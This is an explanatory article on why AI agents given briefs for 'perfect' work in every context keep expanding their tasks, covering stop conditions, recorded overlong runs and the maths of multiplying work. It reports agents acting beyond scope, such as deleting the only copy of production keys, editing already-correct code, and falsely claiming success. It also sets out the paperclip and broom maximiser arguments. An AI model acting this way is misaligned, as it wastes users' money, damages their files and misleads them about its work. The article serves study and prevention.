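# Endless task expansion in AI agents asked for "perfect" work in every context: why it happens and how to set an end

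## How an AI agent decides to carry on or stop

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, receives the result and chooses its next step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search a company's files, write a document, run a program and send a message before it hands anything back. The user gives the agent its task in an instruction called a brief, and may then leave it alone until it finishes.

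A request to repair a broken program is complete when the program works, but a request for something perfect in all circumstances has no such end point. The agent can always write another version, cover another case or run another check, and each addition can be sensible on its own. Task expansion is the growth of the work during a run as the agent adds variants (alternative versions of the output), new circumstances, checks or sub-tasks. How far it can go depends on what ends the agent's loop, which is a cruder mechanism than the word "decides" suggests.

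### The loop, turn by turn

Two pieces of software take part, the model and the runtime. The model only produces text. The runtime is an ordinary program that passes text to the model and reads its output. To open a file, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and the runtime carries it out.

Anthropic's *agent loop*, a documentation page for developers building agents on its Claude models, describes the cycle an agent runs through. The runtime gives the model the brief, a description of the available tools and the history so far. The model replies with text, tool calls or both. The runtime executes any calls and adds the results to the working text, which is everything the model can read. The model then rereads all of it and replies again, and each pass through this loop is called a turn.

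The same page follows one short run. The brief is to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts.

1. The model calls for a test run, and three tests fail.
2. It reads the file and the tests.
3. It edits the file and runs the tests again, and all of them pass.
4. It writes a sentence reporting the repair and calls no tool, so the loop ends.

No separate component tracked how much work was left. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, the program around the model is "purely mechanical", the model decides when to stop, and no hidden calls check for completion. In the auth.ts run, the evidence for stopping came from the test results, which happened to be in the working text when the model produced its fourth reply.

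### What the runtime takes as the end

A stop condition is the rule that ends a run. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), an ordinary prompted run ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The runtime has no direct access to that judgement, so it checks for an outward sign. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building kit, the sign is a reply that contains text of the required type and no tool calls.

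That rule depends only on whether the reply contains a tool call. The run ends if the model suggests forty more improvements without calling a tool, and it continues if the model runs one more search, even if the work was good enough ten turns ago. GitHub uses separate signals for the end of the loop and the completion of the task. The first fires whenever the loop ends, while the second appears only if the model explicitly declares the task fulfilled, which it may never do in normal chat.

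In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) reviewed the documentation of seventeen agent frameworks, software libraries that give developers a ready-made loop, and recorded what determines whether each loop continues or stops. They chose the frameworks by hand to cover the field, rather than by sampling, and fixed their categories before collecting the evidence. Thirteen frameworks, in their usual mode of use, rely on a signal that the model generates, and three rely on state that the runtime keeps. They left CrewAI unclassified because its documentation gives a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion.

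| What the runtime reads | Where the signal comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without tool calls | Model | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, Agno |
| A call to a special "finished" tool | Model | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT's classic loop |
| An agreed phrase in the text | Model | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| An event or condition in the program's own state | Runtime | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify |
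| A counter that reaches its limit | Runtime | Semantic Kernel |

Many frameworks combine these methods. LangGraph supports explicit conditions and also has a ready-made loop that stops when tool calls stop. Vercel's kit uses the same rule with a default cap of twenty steps. The count of thirteen comes from seventeen selected frameworks at two points in time, so it doesn't measure market share, and defaults can change. Still, Wang and colleagues read the source code of five other runtimes inside deployed products, including Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands, and found that all five also rely on tool calls. OpenHands marks a run as finished when the model replies with text alone, so a run that stops making tool calls halfway through the task is also marked as finished.

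Reaching the cap does not show that the task is done. Wang and colleagues class the cap as a "backstop, not evidence of task completion". OpenAI's kit raises an error when a run exceeds its cap, and in the documentation's sample fallback message the agent says that it could not finish and asks for a narrower request. A second OpenAI guide, also titled *Running agents*, lists turn limits under failures, next to tool errors. The default cap is 5 in Semantic Kernel, 10 in Home Assistant and 500 in OpenHands. Developers set these numbers before any user had written a brief, so they cannot reflect the task in hand. In the auth.ts run, a cap of two turns would have ended the work before the agent edited anything. A cap is useful because it limits the resources used by a run that will not end, but the output at that moment may be half-finished or may have been ready long before.

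In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep making costly calls with no effective limit. Their tool flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one, the loop ran for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and each pass added to the message history that the next call had to process. The loop would have ended if the model had stopped requesting searches, but Hou and colleagues still count it as unbounded because an exit that depends on model output isn't guaranteed. Their scan looks only for faults visible in source code, so it would not flag an agent that has a proper cap but a brief it can never finish.

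The model can also signal completion too early. In a telecom support task that Wang and colleagues recorded, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, but the model signaled completion at 27.5 and the runtime stopped.

### A brief with no end in it

Suppose a company asks an agent to "write the perfect welcome message for our app, one that works for every user in every context." The app has 6 languages, 5 types of customer, 4 channels (such as email and push notifications), 4 screen sizes and 3 tones of voice. A context is one combination of these, such as a friendly German push notification for a new business customer on a small phone. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 contexts.

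After the agent writes a decent draft on its first turn, it has to decide whether its next reply should contain a tool call. For auth.ts it could use the test results to decide, but here the working text contains nothing that can settle the question.

Part of the trouble is that "perfect" is not a usable standard. A message must be able to meet a usable standard, and someone must be able to check that it has, as with a 120-character limit or a requirement to include the user's name. The agent can compare two drafts and prefer one, but this doesn't show that a third draft wouldn't be better, so comparing drafts never gives it a reason to stop.

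"Every context" fails for a different reason, which is that the brief doesn't list the contexts. The illustration's total of 1,440 is finite only because the illustration fixed five lists in advance, and none of them are in the brief. An agent could reasonably separate first-time users from returning ones, which doubles the count to 2,880, and then consider people who use screen readers or open the app offline. Real users are in all of these situations, so the brief gives the agent no basis for leaving any of them out.

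To know when to stop, an agent needs both a clear standard in place of "perfect" and a closed list in place of "every context". If the list is open, the agent moves on to another context each time a message meets the standard. Even with a closed list of 1,440 contexts, it can go on polishing the first entry if it has no standard for when that entry is done.

A sensible model may well take the wording as loose talk and return a single good message. The rule that ends the loop permits a run of one turn or five hundred, and vague tasks do sometimes produce short runs. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) reports that an agent built on a small model failed at deliberately ambiguous tasks partly because it gave up too soon. The length of the run therefore depends on the model's habits and the runtime's settings, and the brief does not force endless work. Anthropic warns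 developers that, without limits, a run can go on for a long time on open-ended prompts such as "improve this codebase".

Some settings push agents towards longer runs. In the autopilot mode of GitHub's agent, if the loop ends before the model has declared the task complete, the runtime inserts a message telling it to keep working and not to declare completion while steps remain. This is a reasonable fix for an agent that quits halfway through a repair. It suits the welcome message less well, because an agent that takes the brief literally will always have another step to do.

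### Expansion, repetition and unauthorised action

When a run goes on too long, the cause may be something other than task expansion, and the bill alone is not enough to identify it.

Task expansion is most often confused with repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines repetition strictly, as calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more turns in a row, and found it in 28.9% of one model's samples and 12.4% of another's. One agent sent the text "HEAD NORTH" to a terminal three times. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), 31% of the small-model agents' failed actions under the standard set-up exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same run. A program can detect repetition by comparing each call with the log. This check misses expansion, because a Portuguese email and a German push notification are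 different pieces of work, and both may succeed.

The border is less clear under a looser definition. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts a group of steps as a loop if they repeat the same action or the same intent without advancing the task. The fortieth rewording of one greeting for one context might qualify, depending on what "advancing" means, but nobody has defined that for a message that has to be perfect. *Sentry* (2026), which presents a method for recovering from agent failures during a run, leaves a similar gap. It has separate labels for looping, over-exploration and bad timing at the end, and the last covers an agent that keeps acting after the task is effectively complete. That label fits an overlong auth.ts run well, but the welcome-message brief doesn't define a point at which the task is complete.

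An agent can act without permission even in a short run. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four agent products to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was the only copy of some production passwords and keys. Three of the four products deleted that copy. Because the tidying itself succeeded, Qu and colleagues treat the fault as one of authorisation, not ability. They define an overeager action as one that the prompt does not authorise, even implicitly, and that either changes something or reads a sensitive location. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use a broader test, which is whether the agent went beyond what a reasonable user would expect while pursuing that user's own goal. One of their set-ups contains only questions, such as why a piece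 of code is slow, and they watch for agents that start changing the code.

An agent can keep expanding a task without exceeding its permissions. A user who asks for a message that works in every context has arguably authorised all 1,440 versions. In paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code's rate of overeager actions was zero when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope, meaning what the agent may work on and change, and 17.1% when they removed that passage. Telling the agent to edit only the welcome text would likewise protect the rest of the app, but it would not tell the agent how many welcome texts to write.

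The same agent can show both faults, generating new work and repeating old work. Nachkov and colleagues let their agent invent its own tasks over several runs, and it produced a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and more, though here the designers had asked for new tasks. The agent also got stuck rereading the same files, and when it failed to record a finished task, it sometimes set itself that task again. These are qualitative observations of one small model.

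A single run on the welcome message could show all three faults. The agent expands the task by adding a version for returning users, then one for tablets. When the translation service rejects a request, the agent sends the same request four more times. The German text is then too long for the smallest screen, so the agent rewrites the layout code of the sign-up page, which is outside its scope. A check for duplicate calls would catch the four repeated requests, and a restriction on file access would block the layout change. Neither control would stop the agent from adding the versions for returning users and tablets, or any further versions.

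## Recognising an expanding task: recorded runs and warning signs

The welcome-message run is invented, but programmers have recorded real runs in which the work kept growing. Some counted what the agent added, while others have little evidence beyond the bill.

### Two hundred requests for better code

*The highest quality codebase* (Gricha, 2025) describes an experiment on a small working app with four or five screens and around 20,000 lines of code. A script ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the app 200 times with the same prompt. The prompt opened with "Ultrathink. You're a principal engineer. Do not ask me any questions." It went on: "We need to improve the quality of this codebase. Implement improvements to codebase quality." The keyword "Ultrathink" makes Claude Code reason for longer. On each pass, the agent saw the code that earlier passes had left but had no memory of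 writing it.

By the end the app had about 84,000 lines of code, four times as many as before, and the number of automated tests had gone from around 700 to 5,369. More than 20,000 lines were general-purpose utilities, which Gricha considers unmaintainable and in some cases replaceable with ready-made libraries. Gricha could find no reason for one new function, which checked whether a key contained suspiciously few different characters. The agent also imported a style of error handling from Rust, a different programming language. It neglected the most important tests, which operate the whole app to confirm that it still works. The app did still work, but it had no new features and a few new bugs.

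Each of the 200 runs ended by itself, and a script launched the next one, so the experiment can't show that an agent left alone would have carried on for 200 rounds. But fresh starts on already "improved" code led to still more code, and the agent never turned to removing the surplus.

In the long discussion of Gricha's post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, nobody mentions a pass in which the agent answered that nothing needed doing. Several readers blamed the prompt. The agent was told that the code needed improving and that it must improve it without asking questions, so leaving the code alone would have meant disobeying. One reader suggested adding "or tell me that it is already in an optimal state", which might have let the agent stop making changes, though nobody there reported trying it.

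Controlled tests suggest that the prompt was only part of the problem. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built 200 programming tasks in which the right response is to change nothing, such as when a reported bug has already been fixed. They tested five models in four agent programs, and even the best models made undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug before changing the code helped somewhat, but it also made them leave the code alone when the bug had been only partly fixed.

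*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports a smaller test with newer models. The agents were asked to review and fix five pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) that were already correct. Over 25 runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. When an external checker had first reported that there was nothing to act on, none of the three models changed anything in any of 75 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample, and an unneeded edit of eight or twenty lines is far from endless work. But an agent that usually edits correct code when asked to review it will, if asked repeatedly, produce the sort of growth that Gricha recorded.

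Eleven months before that experiment, Woolf (2025) tried something similar in *write better code*, sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and running the returned code himself. The model wasn't running as an agent and is now several generations old, so the result is more useful as history than as evidence about current agents. Given a million random integers between 1 and 100,000, the program had to find the difference between the smallest and the largest whose digits add up to 30.

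The first answer took 657 milliseconds to run. Woolf then sent "write better code" four times, and the new versions ran 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and about 100 times as fast as the first, though he had to fix the second of these before it would work. The last version also had "enterprise-level features" (the model's phrase), including logging for a monitoring system, a handler for forced shutdowns and a decorated table of results. Woolf concluded that "better" was far too open-ended for someone who only wanted a faster algorithm.

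Woolf started again with a definition of what he wanted, which included writing no code beyond what the puzzle needed. The first answer was already 59 times as fast as the original baseline. Three requests later the code was 100 times as fast and far shorter than the "enterprise" version, and at the fourth request the model's reply included an objection that it had reached the "theoretical minimum time complexity possible for this problem". None of the four rounds of "write better code" had produced such an objection. It wasn't a reliable sign that the work was finished, because the code was adding up the digits wrongly and Woolf had to ask for the repair himself.

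Woolf could time every version, whereas Gricha's prompt gave the agent nothing to measure. The most bloated of Woolf's versions was also the fastest in its series. Growth in the output is a reason to look more closely at a run, but the extra work is sometimes worth having.

### Three overlong runs from ordinary use

One developer raced Claude Code on a maintenance job in a program of more than a million lines. The way the program handled requests was about to change, and the job was to list every place where data from one request could leak into the next, with a failing test for each leak. The developer finished in about four hours with almost no AI help. After seven hours and 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, which providers charge for), the agent was still working.

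By then the agent had declared success several times. Its first report named two critical faults but missed the example of a leak that the developer had put in the brief. When the developer pointed this out, the agent wrote search scripts, accepted their empty result and declared success again. Over the following rounds it tended to write a new script instead of repairing the old one, until more than thirty scripts, reports and data files had piled up in the project's main folder. This was mainly repetition, in the looser sense of repeating an intent without advancing the task. The goal stayed the same while the agent kept making new attempts at the same search, and the files were a by-product. The seven hours don't show how long the agent would have run unattended, because it kept stopping too early and the developer kept sending it back.

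*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a plainer case of repetition. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, asked OpenAI's Codex agent to revive an ambitious project after a software glitch erased his chats. While he travelled in Europe for two weeks with a poor connection, the agent ran on a remote computer and reviewed the same data over and over. His account bought more credit in steps of $5, more than twenty times on some days. He had never set a limit on these top-ups, and the bill came to almost $500. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken the prompt, which Codex itself had written, "too literally". A model's account of why an earlier run went wrong is weak evidence about the cause, but the evidence for the repeated reviewing and the charges doesn't depend on it.

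The third report, Phoenix's *Agent Sprawl and the Two Constraint Modes* (2026), is the closest to task expansion but also the least detailed. Phoenix describes losing half of a weekly Codex token budget to agents that kept revising product requirements and design documents. He writes that his coding tasks ended naturally when the tests passed. He rates the risk of sprawl as low for repairing a failing test, where something signals completion, and high for design documents, general documentation and rewriting code for readability, where nothing does.

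Phoenix gives no page counts or logs, so readers can't tell whether the revisions added new sections, which would be expansion, or reworded the same ones, which would be closer to repetition. Both seem likely in a run that used half a week's budget. He also sells a book on building such systems, and his contrast between documents and code is a working impression, not a measured comparison. Gricha's result also limits how far that contrast holds, since the app had around 700 tests at the start and still quadrupled in size because passing them was not the goal set in the prompt. The outcome seems to depend on whether the brief defines the job as finished when a test passes, and a brief for code can omit that as easily as a brief for a document.

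### How often it happens

In a survey by the IT services company Cognizant (2026), 97% of organisations reported that an AI agent session had at some time exceeded its expected cost or activity, and 36% reported that a runaway session had materially affected their budget or operations. The respondents were 250 people at director level or above who manage technology spending in American, British and Indian companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They answered online between 27 August and 5 September 2026.

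The 97% is a share of organisations, not of sessions. A company that has lost control of one session in ten thousand counts the same as a company that loses control every week. "Beyond expected cost" also depends on what each company expected, and companies new to agents may have had little to base an expectation on. Cognizant gives three examples of a runaway session: retrying a step that has already failed, calling one tool in a loop, and fetching more data than the task needs. The first two are repetition and only the last resembles expansion, but the survey doesn't separate them.

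Cognizant has a commercial interest in the result. The article is by the president of its American business and ends with a link to a company product marketed as making AI costs visible and predictable. This is a reason to treat "runaway" as a marketing category, though it doesn't make the answers false. The survey's more useful finding may be that only 32% of the organisations had an automatic breaker for agents stuck in a loop, the least used safeguard on the list. Even where these breakers are in place, they are designed to detect repetition rather than a task that keeps expanding.

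*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 code repositories whose developers had made their conversations with coding agents public. A language model read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. In 10.20% of the episodes, the fault was "self-initiated overreach", meaning the agent took actions beyond the stated scope.

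That share is of the recorded disagreements, not of sessions, and comes to about 1,640 episodes. Even if each had happened in a different session, only 8% of the sessions would contain one. But the method leaves out overreach that nobody complained about. The discarded records include about 2,060 in which the agent did something unrequested and the developer showed no displeasure, more than the number that counted. The extraction step already had instructions to ignore such cases, so these are only the ones it failed to filter out.

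Overreach also differs from expansion. Tang and colleagues describe two recurring patterns of overreach. In one, the agent takes a question as permission to act. A developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the slides, although the developer wanted all of them in landscape. This was one unwanted edit, and the work did not grow. In the other pattern, the agent responds to a narrow request by adding infrastructure or redesigning the program. This is much closer to expansion, but the paper does not count it separately. Some expansion is classified under other headings. For example, one agent turned a minimal change to a single database column into a full migration procedure. This case is listed under violations of the developer's constraints, which make up 38.33% of episodes.

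Between February 2025 and April 2026, overreach fell as a share of the episodes, and there were fewer episodes per user message. For agents run from the command line, which tend to get larger jobs with less supervision, the fall in overreach was too small to distinguish from chance. Tang and colleagues warn that such trends are confounded by changes in the models and in the kinds of session recorded. The data also cover only programming work by people who chose to publish their logs, so they provide no direct estimate for other tasks, such as writing a welcome message.

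### Warning signs in a log

Without a dependable rate, someone running an agent has to judge each run from its log. That log should come from the runtime rather than from the agent's own progress reports. In 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent misreported the state of its work, typically by claiming success too early. In their tests of unauthorised actions, Qu and colleagues intercepted the agents' commands directly and recorded each agent's event stream as a second source.

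Suppose the company has asked for 24 welcome messages, one for each combination of its 6 languages and 4 channels. A program accepts a message if it is under 120 characters and includes the user's name. The invented log below records the run every ten turns. Open items are pieces of work the agent has listed for itself but not finished.

| Turn | Open items | Requested messages accepted | Words written | Work done in the last ten turns |
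|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 100 | Drafting, translation |
| 20 | 14 | 10 | 250 | Drafting, translation |
| 30 | 31 | 11 | 900 | Translation, tablet versions, a tone-of-voice guide |
| 40 | 58 | 11 | 2,600 | Tone-of-voice guide, versions for offline users |

The run is healthy up to turn 20. Each accepted message takes one item off the list, so the open and accepted counts always add up to 24. The same pattern would hold if the company really wanted all 1,440 messages, with the open count starting at 1,440 and falling. After turn 20, the agent adds items faster than it closes them. The open count rises from 14 to 58 while the accepted count rises by one, and at that rate more turns take the run further from completion.

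The open count can rise early in a run simply because the agent is still finding out how much there is to do. In the developer's race with Claude Code, the agent eventually produced a complete list of a few hundred places to check. Its open count would have jumped then, although the list was the best progress it had made all day. After such a discovery the count rises once and then declines, whereas in an expanding run it keeps rising. If nobody has fixed a check that the work can pass, there is no accepted count, and the open count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

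A second sign is that output grows while no further checks pass. In Gricha's experiment, the app gained about 64,000 lines but no features. Counting passing tests would have hidden this because the agent was writing thousands of new tests itself, so only passes on checks set before the run are worth counting. In a run like Albergotti's, the sign is instead that spending climbs while the agent rereads the same material, and the output may not grow at all.

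This kind of growth also appears in other software. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested coding agents on problems that continue through a series of checkpoints, and the code became more verbose in 75.5% of runs. The average number of highly branched functions, which are hard to follow and to change safely, rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of writing it once. Some growth is legitimate because the problems advance from checkpoint to checkpoint, but duplication is a clearer sign of unnecessary growth, and it rose by 96%.

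A short stretch of growth without gain is only weak evidence of an endlessly expanding task, though. In Woolf's first series, the third request made the code longer and slower, but the next version was more than twenty times as fast. Anyone who had stopped at the third request would have missed that improvement. The sign becomes stronger the longer the output grows without a new pass, but how long to wait depends on the resources one more attempt needs and what it might gain.

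The last column of the table shows the third sign, which is work of a kind the brief never mentioned, such as a tone-of-voice guide. Woolf's monitoring logs and shutdown handler are also examples. This sign can appear before the totals look unusual, because a new category of work is visible on the turn when it starts.

Lim and Neo's audit instructions contain a procedure that can be adapted to detect task expansion. The auditor first checks whether a standing instruction, such as an approved plan, covers everything the agent did. If one does, the auditor reports no fault. Otherwise, the auditor searches the log for changes that no instruction covers: edited or deleted files, installed software, altered settings, anything published or sent. Reading and searching don't count, which makes sense for an audit of unauthorised changes. They have to count when checking for expansion, because an agent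 that reads forty guides to email etiquette before writing a one-line greeting has enlarged the task without changing anything.

Some work that the request doesn't mention is still necessary. An agent repairing a failing test may first need to install a missing library, and an agent translating a greeting may need to look up the product's official German name. In both cases, a requested item cannot pass without the extra step. But the company can accept all 24 messages without a tone-of-voice guide or a version for offline users, so from turn 30 onwards the agent in the table is mostly doing work the task doesn't require.

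## Why reasonable steps add up to an endless task

Most of the extra work in that log can be justified. A tone-of-voice guide could keep the messages consistent, and some people do open apps offline. An agent that judges each addition separately can approve all of them and still end up with a job it will never finish, because the problem is how the additions combine. All figures for the welcome message are illustrative and calculated from the invented brief.

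### Each distinction multiplies the others

Suppose the agent has written one good English greeting. Some users read other languages, so it plans a version for each language, then turns to the brief's other lists. The table adds the five lists one at a time. The last row adds a distinction the agent might come up with on its own, between new users, regular users and users returning after a year away.

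| Distinction | Options | Contexts so far | Contexts this row adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Customer type | 5 | 30 | 24 |
| Channel | 4 | 120 | 90 |
| Screen size | 4 | 480 | 360 |
| Tone | 3 | 1,440 | 960 |
| New, regular or long absent | 3 | 4,320 | 2,880 |

Tone has the fewest options of the five original lists, yet adding it last creates twice as many new contexts as the other four lists produced together. If the agent had started with tone, that step would have added only two contexts. The total is the same in any order, so it makes little sense to blame tone, or any other single distinction, for the size of the job.

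The last row is easy to justify, because someone who comes back after a year and reads "Nice to meet you" will think the company has forgotten them. Fixing this adds two texts for the message the agent is working on, but 2,880 for the whole job. An agent looking at one message sees only the smaller number. It is likely to ask whether the distinction would help some user, but that won't limit the work either, because almost any distinction would help somebody.

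This is also why the brief sounds modest to the person who writes it. The five lists contain only 22 options in total, and the 1,440 contexts appear only when the agent combines them. Five alternative wordings for each context make 7,200 messages, and the three-way distinction in the last row would triple that to 21,600. Ten more yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether the person uses a screen reader, would turn the original 1,440 contexts into about 1.5 million.

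The number of checks can grow even faster. If the agent compares every message with every other one to check for contradictions, 1,440 messages give 1,036,080 pairs.

The company needs fewer than 1,440 different texts, since an email's wording rarely has to change for each screen size, and the company can shorten the list before the run starts. With fixed lists and enough money, the agent would eventually write the last message, so the work can go on forever only if new items keep arriving.

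### Tasks that create tasks

Finished work is a common source of new work. Once the German push notification exists, it is sensible to ask whether it should use the formal or the informal word for "you", and the answer may raise the same question for French. Let *m* be the average number of new items that each finished item suggests. One item then leads to *m* items on average, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. The expected total, counting the first item, is

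1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*), as long as *m* is below 1.

At *m* = 0.9 the expected total from one starting item is 10 items, and at *m* = 0.99 it is 100. An agent that starts with all 1,440 contexts would expect to complete 14,400 items in the first case and 144,000 in the second. Someone watching the run would struggle to tell the two cases apart. If no item suggests more than one other, the agent adds nothing after one item in ten in the first case and one in a hundred in the second.

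At *m* = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value. If every item leads to exactly one more, the run never ends. If the number varies around an average of one, every run eventually ends, but a few are so long that the average length is infinite. Above 1, a run may end early by luck or may never end. Suppose each finished item has a 60% chance of leading to two more and a 40% chance of leading to none, so *m* is 1.2. A run that starts with one item has a two-in-three chance of ending, but a run that starts with 24, like the one in the log, has a chance of about 1 in 17,000, because the follow-up work from all 24 has to end.

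The formula also explains the open-item count in that log. Finishing an item removes it from the list and adds *m* new ones, so the list shrinks when *m* is below 1 and grows when *m* is above 1. The list grew after turn 20 because *m* was above 1.

Real runs won't follow the formula exactly, because it treats *m* as constant and assumes that follow-up items don't overlap. But *m* may fall if the agent runs out of ideas, or rise if it finds more to do as the material grows.

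The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima deliberately built this mechanism into BabyAGI, a program from 2023. He shared the original agent on 28 March and then cut it down to 140 lines. *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, describes a loop in which a language model creates tasks, carries them out and puts them in order, while a database stores the results for later tasks to use. The user supplies an objective and a first task. After each task, the program prompts the model to create new ones based on the result.

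LangChain, a software library for building agents, has its own version of BabyAGI. According to LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, the parts run in a "(potentially-)infinite loop". The function that prompts the model for new tasks receives the objective, the latest task and its result, and the list of tasks still waiting. None of these inputs specifies how many tasks would be enough, so the model's suggestions determine *m*.

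Nakajima warned users that running the script continuously could lead to high API usage, meaning many paid calls to the model. This warning is about cost and doesn't give a value for *m*. The early program could also do less than its reputation suggested. Fortune (2023) reported that the original version didn't execute its responses, though other developers soon made versions that could act. Given the welcome-message brief, the original could have listed tasks and written an answer to each, but it couldn't have sent a welcome message.

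One of Nakajima's later designs, BabyCatAGI, removed the feedback. According to the developer-tools company E2B, its task-creating step runs once, and the executing step then works through the list. Finished tasks can no longer add to the list, so *m* is zero and the total is the length of the first list. However, the agent also can't add a step when a task turns out to need one, such as looking up the product's official German name. Planning once doesn't prevent multiplication either, since a model can write a list of 1,440 tasks in a single planning step. Nakajima has since archived the original program, and the project now called *BabyAGI* is an experimental framework for an agent that builds itself.

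Better memory doesn't give the task an end. Nachkov and colleagues' agent invents its own tasks, and these were most varied when they told it to store each task with the action and the outcome. This was an improvement for them because they wanted an agent that keeps exploring. For the welcome message, the same memory would stop the agent from writing the Portuguese email twice, but the agent could still think of other things to add.

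### An evaluator that always finds something

Suppose the agent finishes all 1,440 messages and every one is flawless. An evaluator, a model or program that judges whether the output meets the stop condition, then checks each message once. It catches every real fault, but in 2% of checks on good messages it raises a false alarm, meaning it reports a fault that isn't there.

The expected number of false alarms is 1,440 × 0.02, or about 29. The chance that the evaluator passes every message falls quickly as the number of messages grows. If the errors are independent, that chance is 62% for 24 messages (0.98^24) but about 2 in 10 trillion for 1,440 (0.98^1,440).

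The agent can't tell these reports from real ones, so it rewrites 29 good messages. What happens next depends on which messages the evaluator rechecks. If it rechecks only the ones it flagged, it will probably flag one or none of them again, and the whole process will take about 1,469 checks on average. The task-creation formula gives this total with *m* = 0.02, because 2% of checks lead to another check.

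A more cautious rule would require one complete pass over all 1,440 messages with no faults reported. This is reasonable, because rewriting one message can make it contradict another. But the agent would need more than 4 trillion passes on average. The evaluator's false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000 for the first pass to have even a 50% chance of being clean.

Adding checks makes this worse. If the evaluator judges each message separately on spelling, length, tone, clarity and cultural fit, with a 2% false-alarm rate on each, it will flag about 138 of the flawless messages instead of 29. With a single check per message and independent errors, taking the majority of three verdicts would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.12% and raise the chance of a clean pass to 18%. But the errors may well not be independent, because an evaluator that wrongly flags a certain phrase is likely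 to flag it all three times. It will then keep rejecting the same message until the agent happens to drop the phrase.

The 2% is an assumption, and actual rates will vary with the evaluator and the question it answers. For an AI reviewer, 2% may be too low. The models that reviewed five correct pull requests changed the code in most of their runs. But they had been told to review and fix the code, which encouraged changes, so the result isn't a false-alarm rate for an evaluator that only answers yes or no.

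### Doubt that never reaches zero

Even an evaluator that raises no false alarms can leave room for one more check, because it may have missed something. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built an argument on this in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. His earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), mentioned plainly endless goals, such as calculating the decimal places of pi. The book's argument is more surprising because it begins with a goal that appears to have an end, to make a million paperclips and stop.

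The agent in the argument always chooses the action with the highest expected score, and its score depends only on whether it has met the goal. Suppose it has made a million paperclips. It may have miscounted, so a reasonable agent "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed. Halting would leave its chance of success unchanged, but counting again would raise it slightly, because the agent may find and correct a mistake. The score doesn't penalize the effort of recounting, so the agent counts again. The same reasoning applies after every later count.

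If there is a 10% chance that the finished welcome message contains a hidden fault, and each check would find a real fault half the time, the chance of a fault falls to 5.3% after one clean check, about 1 in 9,000 after ten, and about 1 in 9 million after twenty. These figures assume that each check has a fresh chance of catching the fault, which is optimistic if the evaluator has the same blind spot every time. The chance never reaches zero, so a rule that demands certainty would keep the agent checking forever, while a rule that accepts a 0.1% risk would let it stop after seven clean checks.

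*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) makes the same point with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. In *AI Alignment*, the MIRI talk that inspired his, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water earns no extra credit. But a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will use any spare resources to push that probability higher. It keeps fetching pails in case there is a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

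Soares contrasts this with the limited goal Mickey presumably had in mind, which was for the broom to "not try too hard". He traces the trouble to the instruction to maximise the expected score, which makes a bounded goal open-ended. He adds that a system with a limited overall task can contain a part that maximises something without limit. An example would be an agent with a modest task whose evaluator rewards every further reduction in doubt.

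Both arguments assume that extra effort doesn't lower the agent's score. If each check did lower it, another check would eventually gain less than it lost, and the agent would stop. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013), a paper on problem-solving with limited resources, dismisses agents that are indifferent to computing time for a related reason: they would be satisfied with a procedure that never finished. The paper also notes that to guarantee the shortest solution, an algorithm must find it and verify that no shorter one exists. A request for "perfect" work requires the same kind of guarantee, but a greeting doesn't even have a measure, like length, that the agent could use to verify it.

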